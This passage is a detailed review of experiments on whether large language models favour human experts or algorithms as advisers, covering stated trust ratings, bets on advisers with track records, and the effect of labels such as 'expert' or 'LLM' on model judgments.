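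Bo and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line for each model, predicting its gap on a task from the human gap on the same task. All eight slopes were positive and significant. The larger models had steeper slopes, meaning that their stated aversion rose more with the human gap, even though their average gaps were lower in three of the four families.

Wu and colleagues found that, among the models with published weights they tested, larger ones matched human answers more closely. On text experiments, the correlation between model size and fit to human answers was 0.81. Their experiments dealt with everyday reasoning, not trust in algorithms.

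### Changing the name or the goal

Hou and Jung had shown that the wording of a label affects people's responses. Bo and colleagues checked how much the word "algorithm" mattered by changing the machine's label in two further versions of the 2024 test. One version called the machine an "LLM agent", and the other gave it an expert title to match the human's, such as "autonomous driving algorithm" for driving a car.

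The models trusted the "LLM agent" less than a plain algorithm, and the expert algorithm more than a plain one. They still trusted the human significantly more in both versions, so the aversion did not arise just because only the human had a professional title. But the size of the gap depends on the label, so a figure such as 8.61 describes a model's response to a particular pair of words, not its general level of trust in machines.

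Stated trust also depends on the purpose of the decision. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate human experts and algorithmic tools for fairness, trust, liking and usefulness. Across six decision-making tasks, it gave algorithmic tools lower trust ratings when the goal was human-centred than when it was neutral, and higher ratings when the goal was machine-centred. Human participants' preferences between decision methods followed a similar pattern.

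This resembles Castelo and colleagues' finding that people become less averse to algorithms when a task seems more objective. In both cases, the researchers kept the task the same but described it differently. A model's rating for hiring employees, for example, could therefore change if the prompt included a sentence about the purpose of the hiring. Although the study appeared in May 2026, GPT-3.5 is a much older model, so its results belong with the 2024 findings.

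### The January 2026 rerun

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. The average gap was now close to zero. Only GPT-5's gap differed significantly from zero, in favour of the algorithm (p = .04). This is weak evidence on its own, because six independent tests at the 5% threshold would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result even if no model had a real preference.

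Yet each of the six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance (p < .001). This can happen even when the average gap is near zero. Suppose a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other 9. The average gap is zero, but the model rates the algorithm higher on two thirds of the tasks. The real results seem to have followed a similar pattern, because the models still preferred human experts on subjective tasks and tasks that require interpretation.

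The finding that models state more trust in human experts on every kind of task therefore did not hold for the newer models. The domain prediction was that a judge would favour the algorithm on some kinds of task and the human on others. The 2026 models come closer to this than the five 2024 models that preferred the human for everything. How closely they follow people from task to task is less clear, because Bo and colleagues did not publish the line-fitting analysis for the newer models.

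As in 2024, the smaller models as a group were more averse to algorithms than the larger ones, and the effect was somewhat stronger (r = −0.55, compared with −0.42).

Bo and colleagues can't identify the cause of the shift, but they suggest it may come from both changes in the models' reasoning abilities and training text that reflects a more favourable public view of AI.

### Had the models read the human studies?

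Castelo and colleagues published their results in 2019, before any of these models existed, so the training text may well have included the paper or one of the many articles that describe it. A model could then give human-like ratings because it had learned what the study found, a problem researchers call contamination. In that case, its agreement with people would be weak evidence of how it responds to new cases.

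Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models without internet access the materials of published experiments and asking for the paper's title. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases (17%), Gemini 3 Flash in 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. Models with published weights almost never succeeded. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models matched human answers better in cases where their guesses were closer to the right title. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.12, and none was significant.

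This is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question for trust ratings. A model can know a finding without being able to recall the paper's title, and none of this evidence is about the algorithm-aversion studies in particular, which are famous enough to appear in textbooks and news stories.

The trust ratings are better evidence. GPT-3.5's largest gap was for playing the piano and people's was for writing a news article, so it was not reciting the published figures. Both GPT models also favoured the algorithm for estimating air traffic, a task for which the 2019 study had no human ratings. The models may still have learned the general rule that people distrust algorithms on subjective tasks. But the developers of the 2026 models had just as much access to the 2019 paper, and those models no longer show the average aversion it reported. If memory of the study had produced the 2024 result,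 it is hard to see why the effect would have faded.

### Are the ratings old opinions about AI?

A model learns from text that people wrote, so its trust ratings may repeat what people were writing about AI when the developers collected that text. If so, the change between 2024 and 2026 reflects a change in what people wrote. Bo and colleagues give a partly similar explanation.

If so, the human side of the comparison has a problem too, because the models are from 2026 and the people answered before 2020. A gap near zero might mean that models now differ from people, or that people's answers have also changed and the models still match them. Asking people the same 26 questions today would help distinguish these possibilities.

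Some evidence suggests that the opinions models express differ from average human opinion. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) cites a 2025 survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues, in which LLMs expressed more positive attitudes than people did towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match humans across most kinds of work.

Their own experiments tested whether 11 models favour AI as a subject. In one, the models estimated salaries for pairs of similar jobs, and the researchers swapped only the job title. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for comparable jobs.

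These results can't replace trust ratings, because a model could have a favorable view of AI careers without trusting an algorithm over a cardiologist. They are consistent with the direction of the 2026 rerun and with the idea that the models learned from enthusiastic writing about AI, since the people who write about a technology aren't a random sample of the public.

The rerun may also be out of date, since its most recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025. The average gap moved from clear aversion to about zero in a year and a half, so there is little reason to assume that the ratings have stayed the same in models released since.

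### One adviser at a time, or both together?

In the human study, each participant rated either humans or algorithms (a between-subjects design). Bo and colleagues had each model rate both in the same response (a within-subjects design) to match their betting experiment, in which the model sees both advisers.

The change could easily affect the ratings. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people are less favourable to AI when they compare it directly with a human. Models are sensitive to such changes too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which examines the use of models to score material for business research, found that asking GPT-5 for scores together rather than separately altered the measurement. Shuffling the order of the advisers, as Bo and colleagues did, does not remove this effect.

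GPT-3.5 was tested in both versions of the experiment, so its results give a rough idea of how much the design might matter. In the 2024 workshop paper, Bo and colleagues report an average gap of 33.8. Their sample prompt from that version mentions "a well qualified human" but no algorithm. The gap was 8.61 in the version that presented the two advisers side by side, with a named expert for each task. If the human pattern applied, comparing the advisers directly should have widened the gap.

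The design may not be the whole explanation, since the description of the human also changed and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. The earlier averages also need some caution, because GPT-4's average of 32.2 may cover only some of the 27 tasks. Its largest gap on any task was 44.3 and four of its gaps were negative, so nearly all the others would have to be close to the maximum to produce that average across all 27.

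There is also an argument for showing the model both advisers. Experimenters often hide what they are varying from human participants, so that people don't adjust their answers to suit. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that a prompt to a model should instead state what the experimenter varies and the range of possible values, because this makes the question less ambiguous. A prompt that names both advisers partly does this, since it shows that the comparison is between a human and an algorithm.

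Because the designs differ, we can't safely compare a model's average gap with the human average to decide which is more averse to algorithms. The difference affects the comparison across tasks less. If rating both advisers together raises or lowers every gap by a similar amount, the correlation with people's gaps stays the same, and Bo and colleagues found a positive relationship under both designs. The difference also can't explain why the gap shrank between mid-2024 and January 2026, because the models in both rounds rated the two advisers together.

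## How do models react to a record of errors?

The models gave their trust ratings without seeing any record of the advisers' performance, so the ratings can't test the prediction about error history. Three experiments have given models such a record, with human and machine labels, and the results were mixed. In one from 2024, GPT-3.5 often decided against using a statistical model after seeing its forecasts. In another from the same year, most models bet on an algorithm too often, even when the human had the better record. In the third, GPT-4 did neither, and gave human predictions only slightly less weight than machine predictions. By January 2026, newer models mostly bet on whichever adviser had done better.

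### Forecasting one case at a time

In a 2024 workshop paper, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment of Dietvorst and colleagues with GPT-3.5, using one chat conversation in place of each participant. They told GPT-3.5 in the prompt that they had built a statistical model to predict students' percentile rank by grades. GPT-3.5 then guessed the rank of one student at a time from details such as failed courses and weekly hours of study. In the sample conversation, GPT-3.5 guessed 70 for one student, the statistical model predicted 36, and the true rank was 20. For a later student, GPT-3.5 guessed 60, the statistical model predicted 91, and the true rank was 71.

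After GPT-3.5 had considered up to 15 students, the researchers offered it $1 for a final prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth. It had to choose either "Myself" or "Statistical Model" to make that prediction. As in the 2015 study, there were four conditions, which differed in whose forecasts GPT-3.5 had seen. Each condition had 50 conversations.

GPT-3.5 almost always chose the statistical model if it had not seen the model's forecasts. If it had seen only those forecasts and the true ranks, it chose the model 12% of the time. For conversations that also included GPT-3.5's own forecasts, the paper's text reports 34%, but its table implies 66%. According to the table, GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model in 39 of the 100 conversations that showed the model's forecasts. Six of those choices (12% of 50) came from conversations without GPT-3.5's own forecasts, which leaves 33 out of 50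 for conversations with both. The 34% is probably the share of these conversations in which GPT-3.5 chose itself.

A fall from nearly 100% to 66% is still large. But GPT-3.5 mostly abandoned the statistical model when it had no record of its own mistakes to compare with the model's. People in the first MBA study mostly bet on themselves even after seeing both records.

Bo and colleagues also changed the human alternative and added three tasks. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model after seeing its forecasts.

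| Task | Against itself | Against another participant | Against a college student | Against an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 39% | 87% | 44% | 60% |
| Airport traffic | 28% | 94% | 87% | 68% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 98% | 81% | 24% |
| Reoffending by parolees | 93% | 94% | 85% | 11% |
| Film ratings | 67% | 93% | 92% | 72% |

The researchers used the median of GPT-3.5's own earlier forecasts as the "other participant's" forecasts. When these were described as another participant's, GPT-3.5 rarely preferred them to the statistical model's, and seeing the statistical model's forecasts had no significant effect in any of the five tasks. This differs from the human result, which also held when the alternative was somebody else's forecast.

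GPT-3.5 was much less likely to choose the statistical model over a human when the human was called an expert instead of a college student, whether or not it had seen the statistical model's forecasts. In a regression, the expert label had a coefficient of −2.13, which cuts the odds of choosing the statistical model to about an eighth. For example, if GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model 80% of the time against a student, it would choose it about 32% of the time against an expert. In the same regression, the expert label did not significantly change the effect of seeing the forecasts (p = .45).

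### Ten past predictions and a $100 bet

In an experiment published in 2026, Bo and colleagues replaced the long conversation with a single prompt. It listed ten past cases, each with the algorithm's prediction, a human expert's prediction and the actual outcome, all written as 0 or 1. The judge then had $100 to bet on either adviser getting a final case right, and would lose the money if it did not bet.

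One adviser was about 90% accurate and the other about 50%. The algorithm was more accurate in half the prompts, and the human was more accurate in the other half. The researchers used six tasks, the five above plus choosing romantic partners, and gave each of the eight mid-2024 models 200 prompts per task.

A judge that always followed the better record would bet on each adviser half the time. Together, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time for student performance and 69.6% for reoffending. They favored it least for heart disease, choosing the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, with no preference in the remaining answers. Nearly all the no-preference answers in the experiment came from GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers left them out of their other analyses.

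In every task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both Llama 3 models and both Claude 3 models chose the better adviser significantly more often when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. Llama 3 8B bet on the algorithm every time in the reoffending task. Models significantly favored the algorithm in 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, and the human in three. The exceptions to the general pattern were GPT-4 Turbo, which usually chose correctly whichever adviser was better, and Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to choose at random.

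When the human had the better record, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger models.

To check whether something else in the prompt caused the preference for the algorithm, Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms instead of an algorithm and a human. In the reoffending task, the models chose "Algorithm A" 50% of the time. In the student task, where the algorithms' names were random strings, the models chose one of the two 52% of the time once the researchers excluded GPT-3.5, which had favoured that name. The preference therefore seems to depend on the contrast between a human and an algorithm. The controls can't show whether the models favoured the word "algorithm" or avoided the human title, since no version compared two humans.

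### Telling a bias from a failure to count

A wrong bet on the algorithm has two possible causes. The model may favour algorithms, or it may have misread the record. The example that Bo and colleagues printed, from the heart disease task, helps to separate them. Its ten cases break down as follows:

| | Cardiologist right | Cardiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 5 | 4 |
| Algorithm wrong | 1 | 0 |

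The algorithm was right in 9 of 10 cases and the cardiologist in 6. Ten cases is a small sample, so the cardiologist might have had bad luck and still be the better predictor.

Suppose the judge starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely for both advisers (a uniform prior). The estimated chance that an adviser gets the next case right is then (number right + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2). This gives 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, for the algorithm and 7 ÷ 12, or 58%, for the cardiologist. The probability that the algorithm is more accurate than the cardiologist is about 0.93. A method that uses only the five cases in which exactly one adviser was right gives about 0.89.

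With a probability of 0.93, the judge should bet on the algorithm every time, not 93% of the time, because any bet on the cardiologist is less likely to win.

In the printed example, the model correctly answered "Algorithm", but a model that ignored the record and always preferred algorithms would have given the same answer. Swapping the two names, so that the cardiologist is right 9 times and the algorithm 6, would distinguish the two. A model that counts would then bet on the cardiologist, while one that always prefers algorithms would still bet on the algorithm. A model that can't count and has no preference would be right about half the time in both versions.

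By this standard, the smaller 2024 models had a bias as well as trouble counting. When the human was better, they were right only about a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Some preference for algorithms could be reasonable, since formulas have outperformed people in many forecasting studies, but it would need to be very strong to justify ignoring the swapped record. With 9 out of 10 correct, the cardiologist has an estimated 83% chance of getting the next case right. For the algorithm to overtake that after getting only 6 out of 10, the judge would have to start out as confident as if it had already seen the algorithm get 45 of 50 earlier cases right, and the prompt contained no such evidence. With those earlier cases included, the algorithm's record would be 51 out of 60, for an estimate of 84%.

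### The January 2026 rerun

Bo and colleagues gave the same bets to the six newer models from the rerun of the trust ratings. Accuracy was much higher. The tilt toward the algorithm was still visible but no longer statistically significant, with a coefficient of 1.46 (p = 0.06), compared with 2.04 (p < 0.001) in 2024.

These coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, which makes the change look smaller than it was. The first two columns of figures below show the results of both regressions as percentages for a typical task.

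| Models | Right when the algorithm is better | Right when the human is better | Bets that follow the record | Algorithm's share of the other bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 78% | 31% | 9% | 76% |
| Larger, 2024 | 97% | 68% | 64% | 91% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 98% | 93% | 92% | 80% |
| Larger, 2026 | over 99% | 96% | 96% | 89% |

The last two columns come from assuming that a model follows the record in some share of its bets and chooses by label alone in the rest. The share that follows the record is then the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. For the smaller 2024 models, this is 0.78 + 0.31 − 1, or 0.09. A choice by label is right only if the better adviser has the label the model prefers, so the difference between the accuracies shows how strong that preference is.

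On this reading, the models improved mainly because they followed the record more often, and their preference when they don't follow it may have changed little. However, the 2026 figures in the last column are based on few wrong bets, so the preference they show might be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also attribute the improvement to better mathematical reasoning. If they are right, the preference could return when a record is long, incomplete or hard to read, but their experiment did not include such records.

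### Comparing the ratings with the bets

For the tasks used in both experiments, Bo and colleagues divided how often each model rated the human as more trustworthy by how often it bet on the human. A model that rated the human higher 79% of the time and bet on the human 30% of the time would have a ratio of about 2.6. A ratio above 1 means that the model favoured humans more in its ratings than in its bets.

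| | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings without a record | Favoured the human | About neutral on average, with the algorithm ahead more often |
| Bets with a record | Too many on the algorithm | Mostly on the better adviser |
| Ratio | Above 1 for all eight models, median 2.62 | Below 1 for all six models |

In 2024, the ratio ranged from 1.29 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.52 for Claude 3 Haiku. Six of the eight models favoured the human in one test and the algorithm in the other. Of the other two, Claude 3 Sonnet chose the algorithm more often in both tests, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the human more often. By 2026 the ratio had reversed, although the difference was less certain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout.

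The 2026 figure mostly reflects the change in the ratings, together with bets that were close to correct. The human was the better adviser in half the prompts, so a perfect judge bets on the human half the time. If that judge rates the human higher in fewer than half of its answers, its ratio falls below 1 even though its bets are unbiased. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the newer models prefer humans when they bet.

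Trusting cardiologists in general is also consistent with betting on an algorithm that has outperformed one of them. Models in 2024 were inconsistent because they rated the human higher when they had no record, but bet on the algorithm when the record favoured the human.

The answer format can also affect this kind of comparison. A model could rate both advisers equally, but it had to choose one for the bet. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested how such differences affect how closely models' choices match the values they endorse. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, their answers matched their forced choices much better. When they could also stay neutral in the concrete choices, many did so consistently, and the match fell to around zero or below.

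### Why did the two betting experiments disagree?

As the human findings predicted, GPT-3.5 turned away from the algorithm in the conversations, but it bet on the algorithm too often in the ten-case prompts. Because GPT-3.5 was tested in both, a difference between models is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflicting results. Bo and colleagues changed several features at once.

One difference was the alternative to the statistical model. In the version closest to the 2015 study, GPT-3.5 chose between the statistical model's forecasts and its own, and it was far more likely to bet on its own forecasts than on similar ones attributed to another participant. The ten-case prompts never offered the language model's own forecast as an option.

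Newer models generally don't stick to their own answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of its initial leaning a model keeps when it receives outside evidence. A weight of 1 means that the model keeps its full initial leaning and adds the new evidence to it, as probability theory requires. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model that initially favoured one answer by 9 to 1 would act as if it had favoured it by only about 2.4 to 1. The models kept less of their initial leaning when a software tool reported a number than when a user reported the same number.

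The choice of human alternative can't explain all the results, because GPT-3.5 also avoided the statistical model when the alternative was an expert. In the conversations about reoffending, it chose the model over a probation officer only 11% of the time. But in the ten-case prompts, where the alternative was also a probation officer, reoffending was one of the two tasks with the strongest preference for the algorithm.

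How the errors were presented probably also mattered. The ten-case prompts showed both advisers' hits and misses side by side as zeros and ones. In the conversations, the judge had to compare errors of different sizes across many turns, and in one condition it saw the statistical model's errors but no record for the rival. Known mistakes may look worse than unknown ones. Because the ten-case prompts always showed both records, they avoided this imbalance but did not test the exact claim of the 2015 study.

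Both experiments forced the model to choose one of two names. This can't explain why the results pointed in opposite directions, but it can make a weak preference look strong. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a low 0.3. At that setting, a model with an underlying preference of 60 to 40 picks the favoured name about 79% of the time.

The wording also changed, from "statistical model" to "algorithm". We can't say how much each of these features contributed without an experiment that varies them one at a time. By contrast, the 2015 finding in people largely held across different tasks, payment rules and rivals.

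### Blending two predictions

In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 to combine two advisers' predictions instead of choosing between them. Before each round, the researchers told GPT-4 the true value from the previous round and how both advisers had done. GPT-4 then received the advisers' new predictions, gave a final prediction and rated its trust in each adviser. The advisers were two humans, two machine-learning models, two unidentified sources, or one human and one machine. Each pairing ran for 200 rounds in each order.

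Because GPT-4 made no first estimate of its own, the usual weight of advice could not be calculated. Feng and colleagues instead measured which prediction the final answer was closer to:

human's weight = distance from the machine's prediction to the final answer ÷ sum of both predictions' distances to the final answer

Suppose the human predicts 60, the machine predicts 80 and GPT-4 settles on 75. The final answer is 15 from the human's prediction and 5 from the machine's. The human's weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, and the machine's is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The formula would give the same two weights for a final answer of 90, even though 90 lies outside the range of the advice.

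Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that GPT-4 systematically discounted human advice and penalized human errors more severely than machine errors. Their tables modestly support the first claim but don't support the second.

On a scale from 0 to 100, an adviser labelled as human received about 1.5 points less weight than an unidentified one when both made large errors, and 1.2 points less when both made small ones. The machine label made no significant difference in either case. The 1.5-point estimate is only about twice its standard error, which implies a p-value of about 0.04, but the text gives a value below 0.01. The effect is also small in practice. In the large-error experiment, GPT-4 reduced an adviser's weight by 0.287 points for each unit of error in the previous round, so the human label had about the same effect as five extra units of error.

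To test whether GPT-4 punished human errors more, Feng and colleagues let the effect of an error depend on the label. Compared with an unidentified adviser, a human lost an extra 0.063 points per unit of error and a machine an extra 0.075. The total penalties were as follows:

| Label | Weight lost per unit of error |
|---|---|
| Unidentified | 0.226 |
| Human | 0.289 |
| Machine | 0.301 |

If anything, GPT-4 penalized the machine's errors slightly more than the human's, but the difference is too small to mean much. With no error in the previous round, the machine's estimated weight was 1.8 points above the human's, and this gap hardly changed as errors grew. The machine's advice therefore still got more weight after the same mistake, which may be why the researchers concluded that GPT-4 judged humans more harshly, but a constant gap is an effect of the label rather than the errors.

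Even the label effect is hard to interpret, because the tables combine all four pairings of advisers, and only the pairs with one human and one machine can show a preference between the two. The two weights in a round always add up to 100, so when both advisers are human, both are machines or both are unidentified, the weights must average 50 regardless of how GPT-4 treats that label.

Pooling the pairings could hide a larger bias. If every pairing contributed the same number of rounds, two thirds of the human weights came from pairs of humans, and a preference in the mixed pairs would appear at about a third of its true size. But in a mixed pair, any weight the human loses goes to the machine, so the machine label should show a similar gain, and it shows a loss of 0.2 points. The difference may come from the adjustment for errors. Analyzing the mixed pairs separately would settle whether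 there is a larger bias.

The results for advisers with unequal errors need checking too. One column in that table matches the column for small errors to the last digit, so at least one is probably a copying mistake. In the other columns, the human label appears to have lowered the result by 1.6 points for the adviser in first position and by 2.5 points for the one in second.

Feng and colleagues also argue that GPT-4's trust ratings did not match the weight it gave to advice. In the large-error experiment, the human label lowered the weight but not the trust rating. In the small-error experiment, it lowered both, and the machine label lowered trust as well. Both measures fell when an adviser made larger errors, so the ratings reflected performance, but they were a less reliable guide to the small effect of the label.

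### Evidence from newer models

Several experiments from 2026 test how models use an adviser's record. Because they don't compare human and machine labels, they can't show algorithm aversion, but they help explain when models misuse a record.

The simplest test states the adviser's accuracy, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a record of errors. On a question with four possible answers, an adviser that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and a rational judge should ignore it. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other answers, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 27 (3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1). A judge that gave this answer a 25% chance should then raise it to 90%.

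In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found that two small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, became substantially more likely to give a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as right 25% of the time, or never. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. When the stated reliability of a source rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which a Gemma model followed its wrong suggestions rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4's rate changed comparatively little. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that models followed a source more often as its stated past accuracy increased.

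Models can also have trouble collecting a record in the first place. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly chose which of two other models should answer an arithmetic question. One was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one within a few rounds and kept it for the rest of the 50 rounds, even when it was the less accurate one. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found similar persistence in a game with two unlabelled options. At the least random setting, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched options after only 1 to 10% of losses.

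Committing early is almost the opposite of overreacting to a mistake. It also limits what we can infer about working agents from the $100 bets. Bo and colleagues supplied ten results for each adviser, but an agent that commits early never collects the results that might change its choice.

When errors have serious consequences, newer models do respond to them. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, placed models in a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 4.9 times per game with no memory of earlier games, 1.3 times when it remembered a teammate that was always reliable, and 2.1 times when that teammate had failed once, in the first game. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the three figures were 2.6, 0.6 and 2.8, so after one early failure it checked slightly more often than it did with no memory, even though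 the teammate was reliable in every later game.

The spacing of the errors also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate responsible after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the same number of failures were far apart. Neither the ten-case prompts nor the 2015 experiments with people tested for this effect.

A model can also react in the right direction and still make a poor decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculated the best action at each step of 324 scenarios in which a model had to decide whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios, compared with 58% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also in the January 2026 bets. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based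 one after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed one after a failure.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, the most recent comparison of humans and AI, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to assign tasks to a human or an AI worker. They told the models the difference in accuracy and how much the human would enjoy the task. When the stakes were high, 19 of the models gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment than people did, and five always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. When the stakes were low, 17 gave enjoyment more relative weight than people did. Many models sometimes chose a less accurate human, but these choices aren't evidence of algorithm aversion because the human's enjoyment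 was part of the decision.

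## Does it matter that the human is called an expert?

The human findings predict that a model will follow a human expert more than an algorithm, and an algorithm more than an ordinary person. The 2024 bets hinted at this, since GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model far less often when the alternative was an expert than when it was a student. Hou and Jung had found that people also respond strongly to how an experiment describes the human. Later experiments test the prediction without any record of past performance, so the judge knows little more than the adviser's title.

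### Nine experts, nine friends or nine LLMs

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) yes/no questions, 300 from each of three public datasets. BoolQ questions come with a short passage, StrategyQA questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions require moral judgments.

The prompt then reported how others had answered, as in "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The others were domain experts, friends or other LLMs, in unanimous groups of one, three, five or nine. The researchers invented these answers and made them correct at random half the time, so the labels gave no information about which answers were correct.

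The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine.

| Dataset | Nine wrong experts | Nine wrong LLMs | Models' error rate with no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10 to 12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4 to 11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13 to 38% |

The last column matters because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that would have been wrong anyway counts as having followed the group. On BoolQ, nine LLMs raised the usual error rate by about 5 points, while nine experts raised it by about 25.

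Nine friends had almost the same influence as nine LLMs, within 2 points on every dataset. Across all group sizes, the expert label multiplied the models' odds of agreeing with the group by about 2.7 compared with the LLM label, while the friend label made no reliable difference (p = .27). The models responded to the expert label and showed no sign of a general preference for humans.

### One human against one LLM

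In a second experiment, each prompt included conflicting advice from one human and one LLM. Bajaj and Tiganj asked every question twice, swapping which advisor was right, and compared the tested model's answers with those it had given without advice.

When the human was an expert, the models changed their answers in 7% of trials on each of BoolQ and StrategyQA and 13% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, the figures were 4%, 4% and 10%. Of the answers that changed, 81% to 95% moved to the expert's side, depending on the dataset, compared with 28% to 40% that moved to the friend's.

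Those last percentages can make the deference sound nearly total, which it wasn't. Because of the swapping, the human contradicted the model's original answer in exactly half the trials. The published percentages therefore imply how often a model gave up its answer to each adviser that disagreed with it:

| Dataset | To an expert, with the LLM agreeing with the model | To an LLM, with the expert agreeing | To a friend, with the LLM agreeing | To an LLM, with the friend agreeing |
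|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 13% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| StrategyQA | 13% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| ETHICS | 21% | 5% | 5% | 14% |

A lone expert changed the model's answer only about one or two times in ten. As predicted, the expert still had the most influence, followed by the LLM and then the friend. The LLM's lead over the friend is less certain, since the two had equal influence in the first experiment and the difference on BoolQ was borderline here.

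For Llama 3.3, Bajaj and Tiganj could also read the probabilities that the model assigned to YES and NO, which reveal shifts too small to change the answer. On BoolQ, nine wrong experts multiplied the odds that the model gave their answer by about 2,900 on average (7.97 on the paper's logarithmic scale), compared with about 40 for nine wrong LLMs (3.70) and 10 for nine wrong friends (2.31). If the model had favoured YES by 10,000 to 1, nine experts answering NO would have cut that to about 3.5 to 1, and it would still have answered YES.

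When one expert disagreed with one LLM, the odds moved toward the expert's answer by a factor of about 20, even when that answer was wrong. When the human was called a friend instead, a wrong answer from the friend hardly moved the odds. When the friend was right, the odds moved toward the LLM's wrong answer by a factor of about 12.

### Labels on finished texts

An expert label can also appear when a model judges someone's work. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt gave each text an invented attribution to a human author, a human expert in the field, an LLM or an unknown source.

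The researchers then swapped the two labels and measured how much the first text's share of choices changed. The table gives that change in percentage points.

| Judge and texts | Human over LLM | Human over unknown | LLM over unknown | Expert over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 4 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 6 | 3 | 5 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, stories | 16 | 14 | 4 | not tested |
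| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 22 | 6 | 5 | not tested |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges ranked the labels in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The order of the lower three has reasonable support, since all twelve comparisons point the same way, although some of the gaps are only a handful of pairs. The expert's first place rests on a single comparison with an unknown source, made by one judge on one dataset. Neither judge had to choose between a text labelled as an expert's and one labelled as an LLM's.

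The sizes of the gaps don't fit a single scale of prestige either. On stories, Gemini preferred the human label to the LLM label by 22 points and the LLM label to "unknown" by 5, but the human label to "unknown" by only 6.

Both judges gave a reason for every choice, and none of the reasons mentioned the labels. Asking a model why it preferred a text would therefore not have revealed the effect.

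*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), used six judges, most of them models from 2024, but again tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on ELI5. It added the labels "educated" and "uneducated", which shifted four of the six judges' choices on stories more than the human and LLM labels did. For Qwen3 235B, the shift was 74 points, compared with 25. The comparison is not quite fair, because "uneducated", unlike "LLM", is an insult.

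### Is it the human or the expertise?

Changing "an LLM" to "a domain expert" changes both the kind of adviser and its credentials. Neither Bajaj and Tiganj nor Marioriyad and colleagues gave the machine a credential. Bo and colleagues did in their 2024 trust ratings, and the expert title raised trust in the algorithm, but the human was still trusted more. Those ratings were stated preferences. A full test would present advice from four sources: an ordinary person, a human expert, an ordinary chatbot and a specialised system with a known competence.

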